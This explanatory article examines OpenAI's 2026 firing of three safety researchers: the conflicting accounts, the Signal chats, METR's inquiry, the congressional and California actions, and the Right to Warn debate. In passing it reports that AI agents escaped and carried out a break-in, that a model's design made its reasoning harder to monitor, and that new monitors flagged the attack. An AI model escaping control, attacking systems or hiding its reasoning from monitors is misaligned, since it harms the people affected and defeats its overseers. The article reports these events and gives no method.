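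Wang first worked at OpenAI as a policy intern in 2019, later led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute, and returned to OpenAI in 2025. She co-led the programme on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes her as a program manager. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI work so that safety research can catch up. In July, after the Hugging Face break-in, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, 394 of them from OpenAI, signed an open letter calling for pacing.

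The suspicion of retaliation is understandable. Two of the three had been investigating an embarrassing accident and studying an awkward defect in the company's newest models, and the third had given a name to a campaign that could delay its products. Bot Mutiny, citing CNBC, notes that all three had posted on X in September about pacing or other safety concerns, and OpenAI fired them within weeks.

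But several hundred of their colleagues also signed in support of pacing, and no wave of dismissals followed. The company's leaders had expressed similar views in public. On 12 September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators more access, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, had called chain-of-thought monitorability "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". This makes it less likely that OpenAI fired the three just for their opinions. It is weaker evidence against the suspicion that managers disliked how the three acted on those opinions, especially when dealing with outsiders.

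### OpenAI's statements

In OpenAI's first statement, on the day the news broke, a spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", breaking its policies and "the trust essential to our work", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The company also said it had found a pattern of misconduct. The next day, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentioned reports that some of the material may have gone to an outside safety organisation.

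The second statement was a memo to staff from a research leader whom OpenAI did not name. OpenAI later gave it to reporters and said it had been shared within the company on Wednesday 7 October. The leader praised the three researchers' work and wrote that "these decisions were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". The leader also strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations. The researchers did not publish these until the next day, so OpenAI must already have had their letter, and the memo was probably a reply to it.

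An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch, which reported on the letter on 8 October, that the investigation had revealed a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. TechCrunch also asked which policies the three had broken, how they had been dismissed, and how OpenAI protects employees who raise concerns. Bot Mutiny reports that the company did not answer those questions directly.

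On Friday 9 October, OpenAI posted a fuller statement on X. It repeated that the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026) and said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" (The News International, *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims*, 2026). OpenAI said it stood by the decision. It also said it was "deeply sad about this outcome" and praised the researchers' willingness to challenge ideas (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings*, 2026).

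OpenAI cited mishandled information, a pattern of misconduct and a breach of trust on the first day, so it would be unfair to say that it kept changing its story. But its emphasis shifted and its accusation grew. On 1 October, OpenAI presented the broken trust as a consequence of mishandling information. By 9 October, broken trust had become the main charge, and OpenAI was also implying that the three had left something important out of their letter.

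The phrases also differ in how easily anyone could check them. A reader with the document and the rule could form an opinion about whether someone mishandled it. Loss of trust is harder to check because it is a state of mind. A manager can sincerely stop trusting an employee who has broken no rule, perhaps because she is too friendly with outsiders or argues too much. In California that would usually be a lawful reason to fire her, but it would not support the claim that she violated clear policies.

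"Pattern" is ambiguous in a less obvious way. OpenAI told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once. This could mean that each of them did so repeatedly, or that each did so only once, which would be a stretch to call a pattern. In its statements that week, OpenAI always described the three as a group and never said what any one of them had done.

OpenAI was also unclear about METR's role in the firings. Forlini reported that the company did not link the firings to communication with METR or to the Hugging Face incident. But OpenAI told TechCrunch and NPR that the misconduct went beyond dealings with an outside evaluation group, which implies that those dealings were part of it. The simplest reading is that OpenAI objected to some of its staff's dealings with an evaluator it did not want to name, and had other complaints too.

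### The letter to OpenAI's safety committees

Korbak, Balesni and Wang addressed their four-page letter to the Safety Advisory Group, the Mission Advisory Council and the board's Safety and Security Committee, which they said were responsible for overseeing safety at OpenAI. This was a sensible choice, because a board committee can ask managers for the file of an internal investigation without making it public. By 9 October, there was no public sign that any of the three bodies had asked for the file.

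The letter's firmest denial concerns a leak to the press. On 1 September, The Information had published an article about a secret technique behind the Astra model that supposedly made the model's reasoning harder to monitor. The three wrote that they were not the source and did not know who was, and that the article had damaged their own efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits to such designs. That is a reasonable argument that they had no motive to leak it, though people sometimes leak things that turn out to hurt their cause. OpenAI did not accuse them of this leak in its quoted statements, and the three seem to have been answering gossip among their former colleagues.

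They also mentioned a rumour about a "shared board-level memo". They wrote that nobody at OpenAI had raised it with them, so they had never had a chance to respond to "what we believe is a mistaken assumption". The wording suggests they had some idea of what the rumour was, but they did not explain what the memo contained, who was supposed to have shared it, or what the assumption was. They denied telling the media about their firings.

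The researchers answered the central charge more cautiously. They said they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders "outside the mandates of our jobs", that Korbak had made "every effort" to follow OpenAI's policies as they then stood, and that Balesni had acted in good faith and within the company's norms. But someone can make every effort to follow a policy and still break it, and a company's norms can allow what its written rules forbid. The letter therefore doesn't flatly contradict OpenAI's claim that they violated its policies.

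The sharpest disagreement is over how clear the rules were. OpenAI called its policies clear. The researchers wrote that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". Both could be right if they had different policies in mind. OpenAI has long had general rules against giving confidential information to outsiders, and those may be clear. But an employee can't tell from such rules which records to show an evaluator the company has invited to examine them. That takes a more specific rule, and if OpenAI was still writing it in August, an employee could have done something days before a new rule forbade it. Comparing dated versions of the rules with the dates of whatever Korbak sent would do much to settle this.

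The letter is milder than much of the coverage suggested. In it, the researchers complained of unclear rules, abrupt treatment and frightened colleagues, and worried that the company's norms were changing. They did not write that OpenAI fired them for raising safety concerns, although The News International reported that they had. They accused OpenAI of bad motives in their individual posts. Balesni wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", and he called the firings pretextual. The letter may be more careful because all three had to agree on the text, and perhaps because a lawyer had read it.

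### The three requests

The researchers did not ask for their jobs back, or for an inquiry into their own treatment. They asked OpenAI for three other things.

They first wanted the company to keep Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They feared that OpenAI would use their firings as an excuse to end its work with METR or restrict what auditors could see. OpenAI replied that it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors and would announce details within weeks. The reply was reassuring about auditors in general but left open whether METR would be one of them.

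Second, they asked OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its models. They argued that as long as safety depends on reading a model's reasoning, neither OpenAI nor its rivals should adopt designs that make the reasoning harder to read. OpenAI said it agreed that keeping models monitorable required a commitment from the whole industry, itself included, and pointed to its investments, its publications and the tests it had released for others to use. This is much vaguer than what the researchers asked for, since a company can spend heavily on monitoring research and still release a less readable model because it performs better.

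Finally, they asked OpenAI to support open discussion between its safety staff and outsiders, to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and to circulate their letter widely among staff. In the memo, the research leader agreed with their recommendations, and OpenAI said in its Friday statement that vigorous debate about safety was essential.

OpenAI's agreement with all this gives its account some support, because if the company shares the researchers' aims, it had less reason to fire them for those aims. But a company can easily agree with a recommendation without acting on it. The firings would look more like a response to the researchers' aims if OpenAI had dropped METR or released a much less readable model soon afterwards.

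### Korbak and METR

The three separately described the reasons OpenAI had given them, which differed. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him. A security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. According to Korbak, the stated reason was how he had communicated with METR, though he wrote that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI gave him no details of what he had said or when, no other reason, and nothing in writing.

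That last point is true but doesn't quite answer the accusation as he reports it. OpenAI apparently objected to how he talked to METR, which could have been unauthorised even though the job itself was authorised. He might, for example, have sent material his managers had decided to withhold, used a private channel, or told the evaluators what his colleagues were saying about them. By 9 October, neither he nor OpenAI had publicly described any particular message.

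A technical contact for an outside investigation is in an unusually exposed position. Evaluators can't find out what went wrong unless someone inside explains the records to them, and they soon stop believing a contact who refers every question to the legal department. The researchers made this argument themselves when they wrote that close communication was "essential to building trust". But the company wants the evaluators to see only enough to produce a credible report. A contact who takes the evaluators' needs seriously will probably annoy someone in management eventually, even if he never discloses anything he shouldn't.

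His work also bears on whether METR can be independent. If Korbak secretly gave METR product plans that had nothing to do with the break-in, OpenAI had a fair complaint. If he gave METR facts about the break-in that managers would have preferred to keep out of the report, OpenAI fired him for helping an investigation it had invited. METR probably knows which is closer to the truth, but it declined to comment to NPR. It may owe OpenAI confidentiality, and it may have hoped to keep working there, so its silence doesn't support either account.

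### Wang and the executive's inbox

Wang wrote that OpenAI told her it was firing her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, her case had nothing to do with METR. She says the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it. IT didn't, and she couldn't remove it herself. The executive's messages appeared among her own with nothing to show whose they were, and one day she opened a sensitive one by mistake. She says she told the executive "within minutes" and asked IT again to remove the access.

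Of the three accounts, this is the most detailed and the easiest to check. IT departments usually keep dated records of requests, mail systems often record which messages someone opened, and Wang's message to the executive should be timestamped. If these records show two requests to IT, one opened email and a prompt confession, then dismissal was a very harsh response to a mistake that OpenAI's IT department had made possible. If they show that she opened a dozen messages over several weeks, her explanation fails. OpenAI has the records, and she may have lost her copies when she lost her account.

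Wang did not name the executive or describe the subject of the email. She also didn't say how much of it she read or whether she discussed it with anyone afterwards. An employer would care more about whether she discussed it than about the click itself. OpenAI's claim of a breach of trust beyond the letter could refer to something like that, but it could just as easily refer to one of the other two researchers.

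Reading an executive's email fits OpenAI's phrase about mishandling sensitive information, at least loosely, but not the Journal's first report, in which all three had allegedly shared information with an outside group. The email may be part of what OpenAI meant when it told reporters that the misconduct went beyond an outside evaluator.

Wang warned her former colleagues in her posts that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". By her own account, though, OpenAI did give her a reason, and it was neither of those things. She clearly thought it was false, since she said the reasons were "simply not adding up". Her warning makes sense if she believed the email was an excuse, but then it depends on her view of OpenAI's motives, for which she gave no direct evidence.

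### Balesni and the outside safety groups

Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in an exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, and denied ever having shared any. He invited OpenAI to put any specific concerns to the three researchers in writing, and predicted that it would not.

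This sounds similar to Korbak's case, and the two may have overlapped because both men worked on the Hugging Face investigation. But the letter connects Balesni's outside contacts mainly with another project, an attempt to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable. According to Korbak and colleagues, he was discussing this work with board members and top executives and believed that senior people supported him. He also checked in with the managers above him and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

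That kind of work is hard to do without getting close to secrets. Companies can't agree to avoid a type of model unless they have some idea of which types the others might build, and a lab's plans for its next model are among the things it guards most closely. Balesni could have revealed something just by showing which proposals OpenAI liked and which worried it. An executive who supported the project might still have been appalled by how much detail it involved.

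The support he describes is important, but his managers may have backed the project without approving the particular document he sent. It is unclear from the letter whether they saw the edited materials before they left the company or only knew in general that he was sharing things. If they saw and approved them, OpenAI would have a hard time explaining why it fired him and, as far as anyone knows, kept the people who approved. If he decided alone what counted as sensitive, he was in much the same position as Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, who also edited a document for outsiders and then found that OpenAI disagreed with him about what was sensitive.

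Balesni's denial is also narrower than OpenAI's charge. He was denying a claim about intellectual property, which usually means things like code, designs and research methods. OpenAI's charge is about "sensitive information", which can cover much more, including details of a security incident or an account of a board meeting. The denial isn't evasive, because Balesni was answering the accusation as he had understood it from the exit call. But he and OpenAI could both be telling the truth.

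### One decision or three?

If the three accounts are roughly accurate, OpenAI fired one person over an investigation, another over an industry agreement and a third over an email inbox, all in the same week. Three unrelated offences coming to light at once would be a strange coincidence, so something must have connected them.

A search for a leaker could have prompted OpenAI's investigation, but this is only a guess, because OpenAI has not said what did. The Information's article appeared about a month before the firings, and a company whose technical secrets had just appeared in the press might well go through the messages of everyone who worked on the subject. Such a search could find real breaches unrelated to the leak, but it would miss the same behaviour in people whose records the company did not search.

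It is also possible that the three had done something together. They had worked together since before they joined OpenAI, and the rumour about a board-level memo suggests that some people inside the company suspected a joint act. In that case, the reasons they report would be only parts of a larger accusation that OpenAI didn't explain to them or that they have chosen not to repeat. This would fit OpenAI's remark about a breach of trust beyond the letter. Alternatively, someone at OpenAI may have decided to get rid of three outspoken people and then looked for a reason to fire each of them.

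The distinction matters because some of the firings may have been justified and others not. Wang may have broken a rule that OpenAI enforces against everybody, while Korbak may have lost his job for being too frank with an auditor. Or Korbak may have gone well outside his instructions, while Wang may have made an honest mistake. Wang should be compared with other employees who opened messages they weren't supposed to see, Korbak with colleagues who also answered METR's questions, and Balesni with others who negotiated with outside groups about monitorability. By speaking of a single pattern, OpenAI makes its weakest case look as strong as its strongest. The researchers do something similar when they write of "our firing" in the singular, since readers who find one of them convincing will tend to believe the other two.

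### What each side has not explained

OpenAI had not disclosed by 9 October what information the three mishandled, who received it or what harm followed. Some of this silence is understandable, because a company can't easily describe a leaked secret without leaking it again, and a detailed accusation against a named person risks a defamation suit. But naming the policy that someone broke would reveal no secret, especially to the person who broke it. Korbak says OpenAI did not name the policy even to him, and if he is right, the need to keep secrets from the public doesn't explain that omission.

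It is reasonable to conclude that OpenAI had something further in mind when it alleged a further breach of trust. It made the claim publicly under its own name, knowing that the three researchers might sue and that a court could then make it produce the evidence, so inventing the claim would have been reckless. But the claim committed the company to very little, since "significant" and "trust" could describe almost anything, and the researchers could not rebut the accusation without knowing what it was. There is no way of knowing whether a neutral person would have thought the alleged breach serious.

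The researchers also did not list the organisations they spoke to or describe the materials Balesni shared. They did not say whether anyone had warned them beforehand, or whether investigators had questioned them about the conduct for which OpenAI fired them. An earlier warning would make the company's decision look much less abrupt. None of them responded to NPR's interview requests. They are presumably still bound by confidentiality to OpenAI, so they may be unable to publish the documents that would show they had done nothing wrong.

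The three researchers wrote that if conduct that was normal in September had become a firing offence by October, everyone at OpenAI was "left guessing where the line is". This complaint is fair even if all three deserved to lose their jobs. The next OpenAI employee to deal with an outside evaluator would know that Korbak had apparently been too open with METR, but not what he had done. The safest course would be to tell evaluators as little as possible, though Altman had promised them the opposite three weeks earlier.

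## What later reporting and official inquiries add about the 2026 dismissals

In late October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported how OpenAI had investigated Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Its security staff had asked to look at their personal phones and found Signal chats with an outside researcher, with disappearing messages turned on. Twenty members of Congress then asked OpenAI to explain the firings, and no answer had become public by early December. Federal and state authorities were investigating OpenAI at the same time, but mainly over the Hugging Face break-in.

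### The phone checks

At meetings in September, OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their phones, then wanted to look at their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, a retelling of the Wall Street Journal's story. OpenAI suspected the researchers of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, according to Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* in The Next Web.

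According to the story, OpenAI began the investigation to find the source of the September article about its Astra model, whose design supposedly made its reasoning harder to read. If so, a single search could have led to three firings for such different reasons. The three had already denied being the article's source. Even if one of them did tell Greenblatt something about Astra, that would not make any of them the source.

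OpenAI had another reason to be nervous. Free Press Journal reported that the firings came after a Saudi engineer at the company was arrested for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. The newspaper did not connect him with the three researchers, but a company that has just had such a scare will probably look harder at anyone's private messages.

The published accounts offer little beyond the word "asked" on whether the three consented to the phone checks. An employee in a leak investigation may feel that refusing to unlock her phone would look like a confession. It would help to know whether OpenAI told the three they could refuse, what it said would happen if they did, and whether it copied anything. California's Labor Code generally stops employers from demanding to see employees' private messages, except those reasonably believed to be relevant to a misconduct investigation, so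 the request may well have been lawful.

The September meetings also make the firings look a little less abrupt. The researchers' letter of 8 October did not say whether anyone had questioned them before they were fired. If the security team asked for their phones, the researchers must have known something was wrong. Korbak could still be right that OpenAI never told him what he had said to METR or when, since investigators often ask for evidence without revealing what they suspect.

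All of this depends on one newspaper's story. Free Press Journal, The Next Web and the members of Congress repeated it, but repetition doesn't confirm it. The retellings also differ on who had been messaging Greenblatt, which matters for Wang. Free Press Journal wrote that "some of them" had, while Constantin attributed the chats to all three. Wang says OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email, so she may not have messaged Greenblatt.

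The researchers' denial had become firmer by the end of October. On 8 October they wrote only that they did not believe they had gone outside their job mandates. Constantin later reported that they said they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. That can hardly be literally true of Korbak, whose job was to help outsiders examine the company's internal records. They presumably mean that they shared nothing without permission, in which case the dispute is still about what OpenAI had permitted.

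### What disappearing messages can show

Signal lets people in a chat set a timer of up to four weeks, after which the app deletes each message from both phones. The setting applies to the whole conversation, so Greenblatt could have turned it on as easily as the researchers could. Some people make it the default for every chat they start. An investigator who opens such a chat sees the setting and any messages that have not yet expired.

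OpenAI may therefore be unable to prove that the chats contained Astra's design, even if they did. The researchers may also be unable to prove that the chats consisted of gossip and arguments about published papers. Greenblatt's memory is probably among the best evidence left, but he would have his own reasons to deny receiving secrets, and he is not known to have described the chats in public.

How suspicious it is for an employee to use disappearing messages depends on how many honest people use them. Suppose, for illustration, that investigators think there is a one in five chance that an employee leaked secrets, and that nine in ten leakers would use disappearing messages. If half of the honest employees in similar jobs also use them, finding that the employee does raises the chance of a leak to about 31 percent. If only one in twenty honest employees does, the chance rises to about 82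 percent. Security-minded people often use disappearing messages, so the true figure for honest AI safety researchers is probably closer to half than to one in twenty. OpenAI could get a better estimate by checking how many of its other staff, including executives, use them to talk to outsiders.

How much the security team could read in September also depended on the timer's length, since a four-week timer would have left weeks of messages and a one-hour timer almost none. The accounts of the search mention the setting but don't report any secret that the team found in the chats. Perhaps nothing incriminating was left, or the newspaper's sources may have withheld what the team found.

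Using Signal may also have been an offence in itself. On the day the news broke, OpenAI said the three had handled sensitive information outside its procedures, and an employee who discusses confidential work in a private app could be doing that even if the other person is allowed to know. A rule against this is sensible because companies can't check what their staff told an outsider if the messages delete themselves. Still, using the wrong app is a much smaller offence than giving away a model's design, and many employers would just send a reminder. It would look worse if OpenAI had already warned them.

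Disappearing messages would be more serious if OpenAI had ordered staff to preserve evidence. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California began investigating the break-in in September, and a company under investigation normally has to keep relevant records. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on OpenAI's response to the break-in. If OpenAI told them to save their messages about it and they let some disappear, they exposed the company to legal trouble regardless of what the messages contained. Neither side has publicly mentioned such an order.

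### METR's six days at OpenAI

Korbak says OpenAI's complaint was about how he communicated with METR, while the Signal story is about Greenblatt. The two complaints may overlap, because OpenAI had let people from both METR and Redwood examine its records of the break-in. If Greenblatt was one of those people, Korbak had permission to discuss at least some of the incident with him. If he wasn't, OpenAI's case is stronger, because Redwood's role in the investigation didn't obviously entitle him to hear about the incident from Korbak.

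METR published its report on 26 August. In September Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained to OpenAI in a letter published by his office that it had given "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access". He thought this a poor substitute for releasing the information to the public. He also pointed out that the investigators had said they could not rule out errors in their analysis, which they had done partly with AI.

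The investigators had only six days to reconstruct an attack by hundreds of AI agents that lasted about two and a half days, so they probably had more questions when they wrote up their findings. OpenAI could see what the investigators viewed during the supervised sessions, but it had less control over a follow-up question sent to Korbak's phone a week later. Disagreements over what he was allowed to share would most likely come from exchanges like that.

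In the easy cases, Korbak could presumably explain a log that OpenAI had already shown METR, and he could not send METR the design of an unreleased model that had nothing to do with the attack. But an evaluator who wants to know why nobody noticed the attack sooner will ask how well people could read the models' reasoning, and the answer may depend on the models' design. OpenAI regarded that design as a secret and reportedly started a leak investigation to protect it. By answering a reasonable question honestly, Korbak could therefore have disclosed the information the company was trying to protect.

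Sam Altman promised independent evaluators wider access on 12 September, more than two weeks after METR's report came out, so his promise cannot have authorised anything Korbak told METR in August. It might explain why someone became less careful in the second half of September, if that person thought the company was becoming more open. But Altman did not tell employees to decide for themselves what to send evaluators.

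The agreement between OpenAI and METR, and any instructions Korbak received, would show much more. The board's Safety and Security Committee may know what those documents and instructions said. In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, before the firings, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked when the committee had learned of the breaches, what part it had played in overseeing the investigation and the work with independent auditors, and whether the company had rejected any of its recommendations. The firings made the question of the committee's role more important. If the committee helped set the terms of METR's access, it is well placed to judge whether Korbak broke them. If it played no part, the managers who set the terms may also have decided whether he had broken them.

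### The letter from twenty House Democrats

On 10 August, Rep. Greg Casar had led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic for information about recent security failures. Both companies replied, but he did not think either had disclosed enough, according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

On 29 October he and nineteen other House Democrats wrote to Altman again, this time also about the firings. They sent 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. They wanted to know what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason to fire them. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety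 information.

The lawmakers sided with the three researchers, objecting to OpenAI's decision to fire "apparent whistleblowers" for "sharing information with an outside AI safety group". But the researchers dispute that description. They say they shared nothing confidential, and they have described their contacts with outsiders as part of their work, not as an attempt to expose wrongdoing. A promise to protect whistleblowers might not have helped them, since OpenAI says it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information.

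The lawmakers asked whether OpenAI has fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. OpenAI could easily say no without revealing much, because it denies having fired these three for that reason. The lawmakers would have learned more by asking how many employees had used disappearing messages with outside researchers, and what happened to those employees. Their question about what the three shared is harder to avoid, although OpenAI could say that the answer is confidential.

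The lawmakers also cited an earlier episode reported by the New York Times. Months before the break-in, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. They were told that slowing the tests down would delay the release. OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered Casar on 31 August.

On the day the lawmakers wrote, OpenAI announced that it had replayed the break-in with its new monitors and that they had flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. OpenAI was promoting an improvement, but the result also suggests that the two employees had been right to ask for better monitoring. Constantin's account does not name them, and there is no public evidence that Korbak, Balesni or Wang was one of them. If they kept their jobs after criticising executives that directly, it would support OpenAI's claim that it does not punish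 people for raising concerns, but the claim would be much harder to believe if OpenAI later pushed them out or if they were among the three.

The lawmakers also seem to have been badly informed about OpenAI's pause on its most capable models, which they asked the company to keep until there was independent oversight. In November the company wrote, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that it had paused training and evaluation of those models from 20 September to 1 October. If the lawmakers meant that pause, it had ended four weeks before they wrote.

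OpenAI is not known to have answered by the deadline or in the three weeks after it. It may have replied privately, but Casar had published its August reply within days, so a November reply would probably have come out too. OpenAI could have a good answer and still not reply, because individual members of Congress can't force a company to respond and its lawyers had reason to be wary of written statements about former employees who might sue. Still, OpenAI passed up a chance to answer almost exactly the questions outsiders would need answered.

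### The subpoena, the federal demands and California's lawsuit

The other official inquiries are not known to have covered the firings. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September as part of his investigation into incidents involving the company's AI models, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Duball reported that Bonta wanted more details about the models' security and risks. The subpoena came just before the firings, so it can't have been a response to them.

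OpenAI's security team had reportedly started questioning the three employees before the state's subpoena arrived. That makes it less likely that the company fired them to get rid of awkward witnesses, although the firings came just as the state began demanding evidence. Firing them would also have been a poor way to keep them quiet, since former employees with a grievance tend to be more willing witnesses than those who still depend on the company for their pay.

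The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began its investigation earlier in 2026. It covers OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). On 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents, Axios reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered records of security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The agency's concern was harm to consumers, and none of the listed records are about how OpenAI treats its employees.

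The FTC could still come across relevant evidence. It reportedly planned to send demands to outside AI organisations later and to make executives testify. If METR receives a demand, it may have to hand over its correspondence with Korbak, who has been unable to find out what he supposedly did wrong in those messages. The agency would read them for signs that OpenAI misled the public, and it might never publish them. METR declined to comment to NPR in October, and the investigation gives it another reason to say little about the firings.

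Bonta sued OpenAI in the Superior Court in San Francisco on 16 November (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The state sued under California's laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. The injunction and penalties it seeks over the attack would not give the researchers their jobs back.

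The suit could indirectly reveal more about the firings of Korbak, Balesni and Wang than either side has published. The state's lawyers blame the cyberattack on OpenAI's internal culture and will need people who worked there to describe that culture. The three are obvious witnesses because of the jobs they did there, and a confidentiality agreement does not generally excuse a witness from answering questions under oath. If they testified against OpenAI, its lawyers would have good reason to suggest that they held a grudge or could not be trusted, and might bring up the reasons for firing them. The state's lawyers could then ask to see the evidence.

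### No lawsuit from the researchers so far

None of the three is known to have sued OpenAI or settled with it by early December 2026. Two months is not a long wait for a lawsuit, since Robert Gruendel sued Figure about two months after it fired him and Attaullah Baig sued Meta about seven months after he received notice. The researchers may still be deciding whether to sue, or may be negotiating with OpenAI through lawyers. They may also have decided that a suit would be slow and expensive and would make it harder to find work.

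None of the three bodies they wrote to on 8 October, including the board's Safety and Security Committee, is known to have answered publicly. A committee could review the firings without announcing it, and OpenAI would probably keep the findings private, as Google did after Timnit Gebru's departure. The public would also learn little from a private settlement, which would probably include a promise not to discuss the terms and might also stop the researchers from answering questions about the Signal chats.

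## Breach of confidentiality as a reason for firing

Google said Margaret Mitchell and Blake Lemoine had broken its rules on confidential data. OpenAI reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over leaks, and it accused the three researchers it fired in 2026 of mishandling sensitive information. One innocent explanation for this pattern is that an employee who thinks a model is dangerous needs evidence, and most of that evidence consists of confidential test results, logs and plans. Even asking an outside expert whether she is right may bring her close to breaking a rule. Companies would therefore fire some safety staff for real breaches even if no manager minded criticism. But a company that did want to get rid of a critic could usually find a breach easily.

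### What the companies are protecting

AI companies have secrets that are valuable to competitors and attackers. Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. Algorithmic methods are harder to guard because some can be described in a sentence, and a rival who learns only that an approach works can stop spending money on the others. Once a competitor learns a training method, the company can't undo the leak the way it can change a stolen password. A description of an unfixed security weakness helps any attacker who reads it. OpenAI forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, and cites the importance of its technology to US national security as one reason.

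Safety staff see more of this material than most of their colleagues. They test models before release, learn which safeguards fail, and read the logs after an accident. An engineer who makes the training code run faster may never need to know how to get around a model's safeguards. People with good intentions can still expose the material. An academic who would never sell a secret may keep it in a university email account, which a foreign intelligence service could probably enter more easily than the company's servers.

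After the 2026 firings, OpenAI said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust", ABC News reported. A safety researcher needs access to unreleased models and incident logs to do her job, so managers who stop trusting her can't simply keep her away from them. If they leave her access in place, they are relying on someone they think has already let them down. A company could therefore sensibly fire her even if the breach itself did little damage. But this argument works only if the breach shows that she can't keep a secret, and not just that she is candid with people her managers dislike.

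### The "Right to Warn" letter

The best-known argument against broad confidentiality agreements is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues published on 4 June 2024. Six of the thirteen signers withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

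The signers argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and only weak obligations to tell governments what they know. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, the signers said, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements let employees raise their concerns only with the companies that may be causing the problem. The signers also thought ordinary whistleblower protection was insufficient because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

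Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in a post that Zvi reprinted that OpenAI had published thorough commitments on testing its models for dangerous abilities, but the testing team might not get enough time to finish. An employee who saw this happen might have nobody to tell except the company, since breaking a promise is not necessarily a crime. The New York Times article about the letter also lacked the specifics that Platformer had found missing. Daniel Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied.

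The letter asked companies to accept four principles:

1. They will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other benefits.
2. They will set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the same bodies and with the public, provided that trade secrets and other intellectual property stay protected.
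4. They will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Staff should avoid unnecessary disclosures and try the anonymous process first, but until one exists they remain free to go to the public.

William Saunders, another signer, explained the terms in a blog post, *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He defines trade secrets as details of how a system works that would help someone else copy it and take away the company's advantage. Confidential information is much broader and can include anything about the company that isn't public. Suppose managers say in a meeting that they don't care whether their system makes fair decisions. An employee who repeats this outside the company gives competitors nothing they could use. She may still have broken her confidentiality agreement,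 but the third principle would allow her to repeat it.

### Achiam's reply

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI told the letter's signers they were making a serious error. In posts that Zvi reprinted, he agreed that whistleblower protections had to exist in some form. But he wrote that disclosing confidential information from the leading AI labs could be "outright dangerous", however good the intention, and that the letter would in effect give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose it. He thought a right to discuss risks without using confidential material would have been enough.

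Achiam also argued that the letter could make safety work harder. He said lab employees had long talked publicly about the chance of AI causing a catastrophe, with their leaders' permission and even support. In return, staff had to respect "just one red line" and not share confidential information. If safety staff announced that they might cross it whenever their conscience required, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings, and they would have less chance to notice or prevent a danger.

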